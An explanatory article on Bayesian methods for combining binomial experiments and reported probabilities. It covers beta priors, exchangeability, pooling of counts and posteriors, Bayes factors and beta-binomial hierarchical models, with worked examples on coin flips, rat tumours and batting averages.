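# Combining Probabilities from Several Binomial Experiments and from Different Sources

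## What is being combined: counts, distributions and single probabilities

Combining probabilities means turning several pieces of evidence about one uncertain matter into a single judgement. The evidence may be counts from repeated experiments with a yes-or-no outcome, as when several hospitals each count how many patients survive the same operation. Where nobody has run an experiment, it may be the probabilities that several people give for something being true. The sources seldom agree exactly, whether they are experiments or people. Researchers in medicine, education and psychology use the term meta-analysis for combining the results of similar independent experiments.

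In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people flip coins 350,757 times and record whether each coin landed on the side that had faced up at the start. An earlier physical model predicted that this would happen about 51% of the time, because a flipped coin wobbles. It happened in 178,079 flips, or 50.8%. Individual results varied much more: one person got 780 same-side landings in 1,600 flips (just under 49%) and another got 1,682 in 2,800 (60%). The probability to assign to the next flip may therefore depend on who is flipping. The overall rate seems a sensible guide for a stranger, but for the person at 60%, it's less clear how much weight to give her own record relative to everyone else's.

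### The basic terms

A binomial experiment consists of a fixed number of independent yes/no trials with the same success probability, and its result is the number of successes. If n is the number of trials, k the number of successes and p the unknown success probability, the probability of k successes is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n trials. For 2 successes in 3 trials, this is 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.375 if p is 0.5 and 0.096 if p is 0.2.

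Those two numbers are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown success probability p while the data stay fixed. Likelihoods need not sum to 1, as Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024) show with an example in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*. Eleven possible bakers put bacon in their pancakes with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One pancake arrives, and it has bacon. The likelihood for each baker is that baker's probability of adding bacon, so the eleven likelihoods sum to 5.5.

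Turning likelihoods into beliefs requires a prior, the probability distribution for the unknown before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so the results sum to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. If each baker starts with a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, the probability rises to 0.18 for the baker who always uses bacon and drops to zero for the one who never does.

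A success probability can usually take any value from 0 to 1, so its prior has to be a curve. The common choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and Beta(8, 4) has mean 0.67. Beta priors are convenient because updating one with binomial data gives another beta distribution, with the successes added to a and the failures added to b. A flat prior isn't quite the same as a neutral one, though. The developers of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, point out in a case study that a prior that is flat for the success probability is not flat for its log-odds.

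Odds are p/(1 − p), and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, while 0.2 has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. Odds simplify Bayesian updating because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the baker is either Andy, who has a bacon probability of 0.4, or Bobbie, who has 0.8. A bacon pancake has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 for Bobbie, so even prior odds become 2, a probability of 2/3. If a plain pancake follows, its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so the odds fall to 2/3 and the probability of Bobbie falls to 0.4. The order of the pancakes doesn't affect the result.

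The odds ratio compares the odds of one event in two groups. In a training exercise from Cochrane (2022), which publishes systematic reviews of medical trials, the event occurs in 2 of 10 treated people and 5 of 10 people in the control group. The odds are 2/8 and 5/5, so the odds ratio is 0.25. Analysts normally work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain why in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. Odds ratios of 0.5 and 2 are opposite effects of equal size, but their average is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to 0, which correctly means no effect.

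### Four kinds of input

Evidence about a success probability can come as raw counts, an estimate with a standard error, a full posterior distribution, or a single reported probability. The table shows two experiments of very different sizes in each of these forms, using a flat prior for the posteriors.

| Form of the report | 1 success in 2 trials | 1,000 successes in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
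| Raw counts | 1 of 2 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Estimate and standard error | 0.5, with 0.35 | 0.5, with 0.011 |
| Posterior distribution | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1001, 1001) |
| Single probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raw counts are the best of these to have, but a count is already a summary that omits the order of the results. The order doesn't matter if the trials are independent with a constant success probability. But Bartoš and colleagues found that people's same-side bias in coin flipping shrank as they flipped more, which can't be detected from the total counts. In *Statistics as a social activity*, Gelman and O'Rourke (2024) make the point more generally in response to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that combining independent bodies of data only requires adding their log-likelihoods. They accept this as long as nobody questions the model behind the likelihood, but they argue that people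 should question the model, and that doing so requires the individual data from every study.

Most published studies report an estimate with a standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move the estimate from the true value. For an observed rate r in n trials, the standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. For example, 50 successes in 100 trials give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and a reader can work backwards from those two figures to the 100 trials. Both the formula and this back-calculation fail when the observed rate is 0 or 1. An experiment with no successes in 5 trials has an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty.

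The counts in a two-group trial can't always be recovered from its log odds ratio and standard error. Cochrane's exercise, with events in 2 of 10 treated people against 5 of 10 in the comparison group, gives a log odds ratio of −1.39 with a standard error of 1.01 (the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the table's four cell counts). A trial with 5 of 10 against 8 of 10 gives the same two numbers. Someone who has only this summary can't tell whether the event happened to a fifth of the treated people or to half of them.

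For randomised trials, the handbook chapter by Higgins and colleagues therefore generally recommends collecting the figures for each group, and using a ready-made estimate when, for instance, those figures are unavailable. The reviewer may have to calculate the estimate's standard error. If a conference abstract reports a risk difference of 0.03 and a p-value of 0.008, the estimate is 2.652 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.03/2.652, or 0.011. If one study reports only an odds ratio, the reviewer also has to express the results of every other study in the analysis as odds ratios.

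A posterior distribution fully describes someone's uncertainty, but it mixes the data with the prior. Suppose a colleague reports Beta(8, 4). If she started from Beta(1, 1), she has seen 7 successes and 3 failures, but if she started from Beta(3, 3), she has seen 5 successes and 1 failure. Separating her data from her prior opinion requires knowing which prior she used.

How much a report reveals about the evidence behind it also depends on what its probabilities are about. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider a fellow observer of a coin who might share her probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, for every possible value of the coin's bias, or only for heads on the next toss. Probabilities for all the sequences would normally reveal what she saw, since every sequence that contradicts it would have probability zero, but it would be easier to ask her. Sharing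 a distribution over the bias is much more practical, because two numbers are enough to specify a beta distribution.

A single probability does not show the size of the experiment behind it. With a flat prior, a person's probability of success on the next trial is 0.5 before any data, after 1 success in 2 trials, and after 1,000 successes in 2,000. Ten further successes in a row would raise it to 0.86 for the person with 2 trials but only to 0.502 for the person with 2,000. An average of reported probabilities has to treat these two reports alike unless someone supplies weights from elsewhere.

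Often there is no count to recover. A doctor who gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.7 has drawn on symptoms, test results and background knowledge. The 0.7 is her degree of confidence in one claim about one patient, not an estimate of a success rate, and there is no clear answer to how many trials it is based on.

### Exchangeability

Combining experiments makes sense only if the results of one tell us something about another. Bayesian statisticians usually express this through exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable for a person if shuffling their labels would not change her probabilities. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, writes this as p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π of the labels. For two coin tosses, exchangeability means giving heads-then-tails the same probability as tails-then-heads.

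Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. In one example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, a person gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order. Her probability of heads on the second toss is initially 1/2, but if the first toss lands heads it rises to (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, because she has learned something about the coin. *Bayesian Statistics* (2009) uses the example of drawing cards from a pack without replacement. The draws are exchangeable, but each card drawn changes the probabilities for the next.

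A theorem by Bruno de Finetti links this to the binomial experiment. As Poirier (2010) summarizes it in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes/no outcomes amount to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. A person with such beliefs reasons as if there were an unknown success probability, a prior for it, and independent trials once it is fixed. A flat prior gives the probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6 above for two tosses. The theorem guarantees that some prior exists but, as Bernardo stresses, does not specify which one.

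The same idea applies one level up, to the success probabilities of whole experiments. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, describe exchangeable treatment effects as effects that may well differ, but whose sizes nobody can tell apart in advance. Exchangeability is a much weaker assumption than equality. For example, a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7. Someone takes them out in the dark and names them A and B. She is certain that the two probabilities differ but has no idea which coin has which, so swapping the names would not change her beliefs, and the probabilities are exchangeable for her.

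People have long confused these two beliefs. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior could be realistic for schools when records show that schools differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne had taken "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Schools can differ and still be exchangeable if the analyst doesn't know beforehand which are likely to do better. An analyst who does know can put that knowledge into the model, for instance by using each school's past results as a predictor. Similarly, Bernardo would hesitate to treat all patients' responses to a drug as exchangeable if the patients differ in dose, sex and ethnic group, but would often accept exchangeability within each combination of the three.

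Erik, a reader of Gelman's post, argued that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use. A medical trial about which we know nothing is exchangeable with all the trials in Cochrane's database, but once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial (a mid-stage test of a drug), it is exchangeable with the other phase 2 trials. Another reader, Christian, objected that assuming exchangeability commits an analyst in advance to ignoring order. If 12 of 24 trials succeed, the analyst must make the same prediction for trial 25 whether the successes were scattered or consecutive. Christian is right, and an analyst who drops the model after seeing such a run is acting sensibly but is no longer just updating her prior. Exchangeability is a reasonable starting assumption when nothing known distinguishes the experiments, but analysts should be ready to abandon it.

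According to Higgins and colleagues, it requires only a judgement that the experiments are similar, which they count as a substantial philosophical advantage of the Bayesian approach. The experiments need not be a random sample from some population of experiments, which would be a strange assumption about studies that researchers design in the light of earlier ones.

### Two data sets

Two small data sets are enough to compare the methods for combining counts, distributions and single probabilities. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people who start with the same prior watch separate tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Because the coin is the same, both samples have the same success probability. Each person could report the count, a distribution over the coin's bias, or only a probability for the next toss.

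The five experiments are fictitious:

| Experiment | Successes | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 8 |
| E | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 56 | 138 |

All five experiments test the same yes/no question, and only their letters distinguish them, so before the counts were known there was no reason to expect a higher success rate from E than from D. They may or may not share one success probability.

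## Adding up the trials when all experiments share one success probability

If several experiments share one success probability, it doesn't matter which experiment a trial came from. The analyst can then use complete pooling, which means adding up the successes and the trials and treating the totals as one large experiment. The opposite extreme, which the Stan developers call no pooling, treats the experiments as unrelated and estimates each experiment's success probability from its own data alone.

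### The update

Suppose there are k experiments, with yᵢ successes in nᵢ trials in experiment i, and write Y for the total number of successes and N for the total number of trials. Once p is fixed the experiments are independent, so the probability of all the results together is the product of the separate binomial probabilities:

[C(n₁, y₁) × … × C(nₖ, yₖ)] × p^Y × (1 − p)^(N − Y)

The height of the Beta(a, b) curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying this prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, which gives p^(a + Y − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + N − Y − 1). The terms in square brackets don't involve p, so they cancel when the analyst rescales the result. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + Y, b + N − Y), so two data sets with the same totals Y and N lead to the same posterior.

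The posterior mean, (a + Y)/(a + b + N), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the overall success rate Y/N. The weights are proportional to a + b and N, so a Beta(a, b) prior counts as much as a + b trials.

With a flat prior, the two coin samples (70 heads in 100 tosses and 30 heads in another 100) give Beta(101, 101), which has a mean of 0.5. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.43 to 0.57. The five experiments have 56 successes in 138 trials, which gives Beta(57, 83), with a mean of 0.407 and a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.49. Experiment E supplies 60 of the 138 trials, so it affects this result much more than D, which supplies only 8.

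Since only the totals enter the formula, neither the order of the experiments nor their division into batches affects the result. In *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the online textbook Bayes Rules, a fictional psychologist studies how many people will obey an order to give someone a severe electric shock. She starts with a Beta(1, 10) prior and sees 1 of 10 people obey on the first day, 17 of 20 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. Her distribution becomes Beta(2, 19), then Beta(19, 22), then Beta(27, 24). If the days come in reverse order, it becomes Beta(9, 12), then Beta(26, 15), and again ends at Beta(27, 24). A single update on the combined total, 26 of 40, also gives Beta(27, 24).

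The chapter's general proof assumes that the data sets are independent both unconditionally and given p, but only independence given p is necessary. Unconditional independence is usually false when p is unknown, because each result changes what to expect from the next.

As with the coin flippers, the totals omit any change over time, so Beta(27, 24) does not reflect the jump from 10% on the first day to 85% on the second.

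In *Combining Evidence*, Evans and Guo (2022) require analysts to merge all data sets that they assume to come from the same set of basic distributions before using any other method of combination, because keeping such data sets apart can change the answer. They also require analysts to check that the data don't contradict the model or the prior.

### Combining posteriors instead of counts

Sometimes the counts are out of reach, for instance because, as Box (2022) notes in *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data*, the owners of the data can't or won't share them. If each owner reports a posterior and they all started from the same known prior, it's still possible to recover the complete-pooling answer exactly. Each posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of that owner's data. Multiplying k posteriors therefore includes each likelihood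 once, as it should, but includes the prior k times. Dividing by the prior k − 1 times leaves it in once:

combined posterior ∝ (posterior 1 × … × posterior k) / prior^(k − 1)

For two data sets, this means one division. *Bayesian parameter estimation in the second LISA Pathfinder Mock Data Challenge* (2010), a paper on combining measurements for a space mission, uses this form.

Suppose one analyst has experiment A (2 successes in 10 trials), another has experiment B (9 in 20), and both start from Beta(2, 2), whose density is proportional to p(1 − p). Their posteriors are Beta(4, 10) and Beta(11, 13). Multiplying the two posterior densities gives a curve proportional to p¹³(1 − p)²¹, which is Beta(14, 22). This counts the prior twice, so we divide by p(1 − p) to get Beta(13, 21), the same result as updating Beta(2, 2) on 11 successes in 30 trials.

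Here the mistake only moves the mean from 0.382 to 0.389, but the error grows with the number of experiments. With 20 experiments of one trial each, all failures, the correct posterior from a Beta(2, 2) prior is Beta(2, 22), with a mean of 0.08. Multiplying the 20 posteriors without dividing out the extra copies of the prior gives Beta(21, 41), with a mean of 0.34, because the prior, which weakly favours values near 0.5, is counted 20 times.

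Dividing by a flat prior changes nothing, because its curve has height 1 everywhere. Someone who has tried the shortcut only with flat priors therefore won't have noticed the mistake. The shortcut fails if the analysts report their posteriors as curves for the log-odds, since a prior that is flat for p isn't flat for the log-odds. Multiplying the five log-odds curves and converting back to p gives Beta(61, 87) instead of Beta(57, 83).

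In *Bayesian Framework for Multi-Source Data Integration*, Boulet, Ursino and colleagues (2022) multiply posteriors without dividing out the repeated prior, in a method for predicting safe human doses of a drug from several laboratory and animal studies. They acknowledge that this counts the prior once per study, and recommend non-informative priors to make the effect of this repetition negligible. The approximation is reasonable when every study has plenty of data, but they describe such studies as usually small, and a prior has the most influence in a small study.

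When the posteriors are more complicated than beta distributions, dividing can make the computation unstable, as Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2014) warn in *Expectation propagation as a way of life*. Gelman explains in a later blog post, *Solution to that little problem to test your probability intuitions*, that the problem comes from combining posteriors that are each summarised with some error. Two beta distributions with known parameters don't have this problem.

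Another option is to give each of the k analysts the prior raised to the power 1/k. For two experiments, each analyst uses Beta(1.5, 1.5) instead of Beta(2, 2), and multiplying the posteriors then counts the original prior only once. Vehtari and colleagues object that the weakened prior may no longer keep the separate estimates sensible when data are sparse, which is often the reason for using an informative prior.

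Mixing random draws from the separate posteriors is simpler still, but Box shows that it gives biased estimates. For the two coin samples, it would produce a distribution with peaks near 0.3 and 0.7, while the correct pooled posterior has a single peak at 0.5. Double counting also affects reports about a single yes/no claim. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that multiplying the reported odds counts a shared prior twice unless that prior is 1/2.

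### Testing whether there is one success probability

The pooled posterior for the coin samples has a narrow 95% interval that contains neither of the observed rates, 0.7 and 0.3. Two samples with 50 heads in 100 tosses each would have produced the same posterior, Beta(101, 101), so we can't tell from the posterior whether pooling was a good idea.

The usual Bayesian test is the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for two hypotheses that each contain unknown quantities. The analyst averages the probability of the data over the prior for each hypothesis, then divides one average by the other. Here, both samples share a single success probability with a flat prior under one hypothesis, and each has its own under the other, with independent flat priors.

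Under a flat prior, each possible number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, has probability 1/101. If the two samples have independent success probabilities, the chance of getting 70 heads in the first and 30 in the second is 1/101 × 1/101, or 1 in 10,201.

If both samples share one success probability, the total number of heads is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 200, so a total of 100 has probability 1/201. Given that total, every arrangement of the heads is equally likely, so the probability that 70 fall in the first sample and 30 in the second is C(100, 70) × C(100, 30)/C(200, 100), or about 1 in 105 million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the data, about 1 in 21 billion.

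Dividing 1/10,201 by 1 in 21 billion gives a Bayes factor of about 2.07 million in favour of two success probabilities. For x successes in m trials and y successes in n trials, the Bayes factor in favour of one success probability is

[C(m, x) × C(n, y) / C(m + n, x + y)] × (m + 1)(n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

which is also the formula in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010). The counting terms that cancelled out of the posterior for p are back, because they carry the information about how the successes are spread between the experiments.

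Someone who began with even odds should now be almost certain that the success probabilities differ. To remain undecided, she would have needed prior odds of 2 million to 1 in favour of a single success probability. The example from Pettigrew and Weisberg stipulates that the two people are watching the same coin, so no Bayes factor can change the pooled posterior. The samples are then very improbable, but Beta(101, 101) is still the correct posterior. If the single coin is only a guess, 0.5 is probably a poor estimate of the success probability for both samples.

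### How the Bayes factor depends on the priors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, and those predictions depend on the priors. In *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the question being tested. They recommend recomputing the Bayes factor over a range of reasonable priors. The table shows the recomputed Bayes factors for the two coin samples and for a pair of samples with 50 heads each.

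| Priors | 70 and 30 heads in 100 | 50 and 50 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.1 million to 1 for two | 5.7 to 1 for one |
| Beta(50, 50) for every success probability | 2,800 to 1 for two | 1.2 to 1 for one |
| Normal, on the log-odds | 1.2 million to 1 for two | 3.7 to 1 for one |
| Flat, but favouring large differences | 2.0 million to 1 for two | 196 to 1 for one |

A Beta(50, 50) prior puts each success probability between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so any difference between the two is probably small. The two hypotheses therefore make similar predictions, and the data provide weaker evidence about which is right. The last row uses a type of prior from *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013), which multiplies the independent priors by the squared difference between the two success probabilities. This prior gives very little weight to nearly equal probabilities, so equal results count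 heavily against the hypothesis that the probabilities differ.

The priors matter most when the samples agree. With 50 heads in each sample, the evidence for a single success probability ranges from almost none to very strong, depending on the prior. With 70 and 30 heads, the evidence in every row overwhelmingly supports two success probabilities.

The choice of prior also matters a great deal when successes are rare. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares independent beta priors with the third row's normal priors on the average log-odds and the log odds ratio. For two samples with no successes in 100 trials each, the data favour equality by 50.75 to 1 under flat beta priors, but by only 1.40 to 1 under the normal priors. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on placebo had a fatal heart attack, against 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. These results favour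 equal rates by about 20 to 1 under the flat priors, but favour a difference by about 5 to 1 under the normal priors.

This is because the expected difference between the success probabilities is large under flat priors. If the first success probability is known to be close to 0, a flat prior still spreads the second evenly from 0 to 1, so the expected difference is about 0.5. A drop from 26 deaths to 10 among 11,000 people is tiny by comparison, so it is more probable under the hypothesis of equal rates.

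*Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) criticises the assumption of independence, since most people would revise their expectations for a treatment group after learning the rate in the control group. Dablander and colleagues agree, but they tried a prior that made the two rates strongly dependent without using log-odds, and the same pattern appeared. They conclude that the scale is mainly responsible. On the log-odds scale, rates of 0.05 and 0.10 are much further apart than rates of 0.50 and 0.55, so a prior that expects modest differences in log-odds expects very small differences between rare events. Their recommendation to use the normal priors by default seems right for medical comparisons, where two groups rarely have very different rates. The choice of prior affected their Bayes factors but hardly changed their estimates of the differences.

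The same calculation works for more than two experiments. For A to E, the data favour five separate success probabilities over a single one by about 15 to 1 with flat priors and about 14 to 1 with Beta(2, 2) priors. The interval from 0.33 to 0.49 is therefore probably too narrow for predicting the result of a sixth experiment. But 15 to 1 is much weaker evidence than 2 million to 1, and five unrelated success probabilities are hardly believable when all five experiments test the same question. The probabilities could well be similar without being equal, in which case each estimate should move part of the way towards the others, an adjustment known as shrinkage.

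## Hierarchical models for success probabilities that differ

When experiments have similar but unequal success probabilities, partial pooling is a compromise between complete pooling, which ignores the differences, and separate estimation, which ignores the similarity. Bayesian statisticians usually do it with a hierarchical model, which treats the success probabilities as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data.

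### The two-level model

The standard hierarchical model for counts, the beta-binomial model, has three parts:

1. The number of successes yᵢ in experiment i is binomial, with nᵢ trials and success probability pᵢ.
2. Each pᵢ comes from the same distribution, Beta(α, β).
3. α and β are unknown and have a prior of their own.

The second part expresses exchangeability, since every experiment's success probability has the same distribution before the counts are observed. That distribution has mean α/(α + β), which is the group mean. The sum α + β measures how similar the success probabilities are. If it is very large, they are all nearly equal, which amounts to complete pooling.

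If we knew α and β, we could analyse each experiment separately with Beta(α, β) as its prior. The posterior would be Beta(α + yᵢ, β + nᵢ − yᵢ), which has mean

(α + yᵢ)/(α + β + nᵢ)

As with complete pooling, this is a weighted average, here of the experiment's own rate and the group mean:

estimate = [nᵢ/(α + β + nᵢ)] × own rate + [(α + β)/(α + β + nᵢ)] × group mean

With Beta(4, 6), the group mean is 0.4 and counts as much as 10 trials, so the five experiments have these estimates:

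| Experiment | Successes/trials | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 9/20 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| C | 12/40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| D | 0/8 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| E | 33/60 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

How far an estimate moves depends on the size of the experiment and on how far its observed rate is from the group mean of 0.4. D's estimate moves most because D has the fewest trials and the most extreme rate. E's moves slightly more than B's (0.021 against 0.017), even though E has three times as many trials, because E's rate is three times as far from the group mean. The new estimate of 0.22 for D is consistent with its data, since an experiment with that success probability has no successes in 8 trials about 13% of the time.

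### Learning α and β from the data

Normally α and β are unknown. To find out how well a given pair fits, we average the binomial probability of each experiment's result over Beta(α, β). This gives

C(nᵢ, yᵢ) × B(α + yᵢ, β + nᵢ − yᵢ)/B(α, β)

where B(a, b) is the area under the curve p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) between 0 and 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all the experiments gives a likelihood for α and β in which the individual success probabilities no longer appear.

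Empirical Bayes estimates α and β, often by maximising this likelihood, and then treats the estimates as known. For the five experiments, the best-fitting beta distribution has a mean of about 0.34 and α + β just under 10. The mean is lower than the pooled rate of 0.41 because E no longer dominates. When success probabilities differ, 60 trials of one experiment give less information about the group than 60 trials spread over several.

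A full Bayesian analysis uses every pair of values of α and β, weighting each by its posterior probability. We can do a rough version by hand if we fix the group mean at 0.4 and consider only five values of α + β, all equally likely beforehand. The second column shows how probable the data are under each value, relative to their probability when α + β = 10.

| α + β | Relative probability of the data | Posterior probability | Estimate for D | Estimate for E |
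|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Infinite (one success probability) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaging the estimates for D with the posterior probabilities as weights gives 0.25. Under empirical Bayes, α + β would be 10 and the estimate for D would be 0.22.

More importantly, empirical Bayes understates the uncertainty about every experiment because it treats α and β as known. With α + β fixed at 10, the posterior for D has a standard deviation of 0.095. Allowing for the other four values of α + β raises it to 0.112, and it would rise further if the group mean also varied. This matters little with hundreds of experiments, which determine α and β closely, but with only five, α + β could be almost anywhere from 5 to 50.

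In practice, a computer draws many pairs of α and β from their posterior. For each pair, it draws every pᵢ from Beta(α + yᵢ, β + nᵢ − yᵢ). The spread of the pᵢ draws includes both the uncertainty about α and β and the uncertainty about each pᵢ that would remain if α and β were known.

### One experiment, the group mean and a future experiment

A hierarchical model can answer three different questions, and it's easy to report the answer to the wrong one. Someone deciding whether to use the procedure tested in experiment A wants A's own success probability. With a Beta(4, 6) prior, the posterior for that probability is Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. More trials in A would make this estimate more precise.

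The group mean describes experiments of this kind in general, and adding trials to each experiment improves its estimate only up to a point. Success probabilities drawn from Beta(4, 6) have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Even if each of five experiments had unlimited trials, their average would have a standard error of 0.15/√5, or about 0.07. Reducing it further requires more experiments.

If the success probabilities follow a Beta(4, 6) distribution, the unobserved success probability of a sixth experiment, F, has a mean of 0.4 and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.70. This interval is more than three times as wide as the one from complete pooling. Knowing the group mean more precisely would not narrow it, because its width reflects real differences between experiments.

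### Tumours in 71 groups of rats

The best-known example of the beta-binomial model comes from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Gelman, Carlin and colleagues. In drug tests on rats, some rats in the control group develop tumours even though they get no drug. In the current experiment, 4 of 14 control rats had a particular tumour of the uterus. Seventy earlier experiments had control groups of the same strain. The question is how much those earlier groups should affect the estimate of the tumour probability for the current one.

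The full results in *BDA lecture 7*, from a course based on the book, show 267 tumours among 1,739 rats, a pooled rate of 0.154. The 71 groups range from 10 to 52 rats, and 14 of them had no tumours. If every group had a tumour probability of 0.154, we would expect only two or three groups without tumours. Complete pooling therefore describes these data poorly.

A teaching script from Carnegie Mellon uses a simple form of empirical Bayes. The 70 earlier tumour rates have a mean of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.103, so the script uses the beta prior with the same mean and standard deviation, Beta(1.356, 8.615). Updating it with 4 tumours in 14 rats gives Beta(5.356, 18.615), with a mean of 0.22, compared with the raw rate of 0.286. The script estimates the prior from the earlier groups only, so it doesn't use the current group's data twice.

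This method makes the groups look more different than they are. The observed rates vary partly because the tumour probabilities differ and partly by chance. With groups of about 20 rats, chance accounts for roughly half of the variance. Removing the chance variance would roughly double α + β from about 10, so the current estimate would move further towards the group mean.

The full Bayesian analyses agree. *Hierarchical Binomial Model* (Pananos, Lao and colleagues, 2023) fits the textbook's example in PyMC, a Bayesian modelling package. Its posterior means, as quoted in *Rat tumor in Racket.Gamble*, are 2.39 for α and 14.18 for β, which sum to 16.6. *Bayesian Hierarchical Model* (Li, 2020) uses a different prior and gets 3.4 and 20.5, which sum to 24. Li's 95% intervals are still wide, from 1.6 to 6.9 for α and 9.7 to 41 for β.

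The priors explain much of this difference. The textbook's prior is flat for the group mean and for 1/√(α + β), which is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the success probabilities. Li gives α and β separate exponential priors, each with a mean of 1,000, which favour very large values and therefore very similar groups. But putting either pair of posterior means into the formula gives an estimate of about 0.20 or 0.21 for the current group. Even with 71 groups, the prior noticeably affects α + β, but it hardly affects the estimate for the current group, which is what the researchers wanted.

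### Predicting batting averages

The rat data can't show whether partial pooling gives more accurate estimates, because nobody knows the true tumour probabilities. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, chose baseball partly because approximate true values were available. They used the batting averages of 18 major league players after 45 at-bats each in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the fraction of at-bats that end in a hit, so each player's 45 at-bats are a binomial experiment with 45 trials.

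Their method needed equal variances, so they first transformed each average y to √45 × arcsin(2y − 1), which has a variance of about 1 whatever the player's ability. They then moved every transformed average towards the mean of all 18, by an amount that depended on how much the averages varied. If all the players were equally good, the squared distances from the mean would add up to about 17 by chance. The actual total was about 19, so nearly all of the variation could be luck, and the method kept only 21% of each player's distance from the mean.

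Shrinking the raw averages reduced their total squared error on the transformed scale by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01, and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that such methods would reduce the error by no more than 10% in practice.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
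| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Scott | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage made the prediction worse, though only slightly. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an unusually good hitter and they wanted to test the method on an extreme case. His ability was well known from earlier seasons, so he was not exchangeable with the other 17 players. A version of the method that limits how far any estimate can move gave 0.334 for him and had a lower total error than full shrinkage.

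Shrinkage lowers the expected total error across a set of experiments but can increase the error for a particular one. Someone who cares only about Clemente has less reason to use shrinkage than a manager who has to predict batting averages for the whole team. Efron and Morris chose their examples to show the benefits of their method, but they reported that they had tried no others for the paper.

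When experiments differ in size, shrinkage can also change their ranking. Another example in the same paper uses rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to the rates expected given the ages of the people tested. The highest-ranked city had a rate 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5%, which put it twelfth. The second city, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and moved into first place.

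Stan's case study fits the beta-binomial model to the same players using full Bayesian inference. The data determine α + β poorly, with an 80% interval from 25 to about 210. At the lower end, a player's own 45 at-bats get more weight than the group mean, while at the upper end they get less than a fifth of the total weight.

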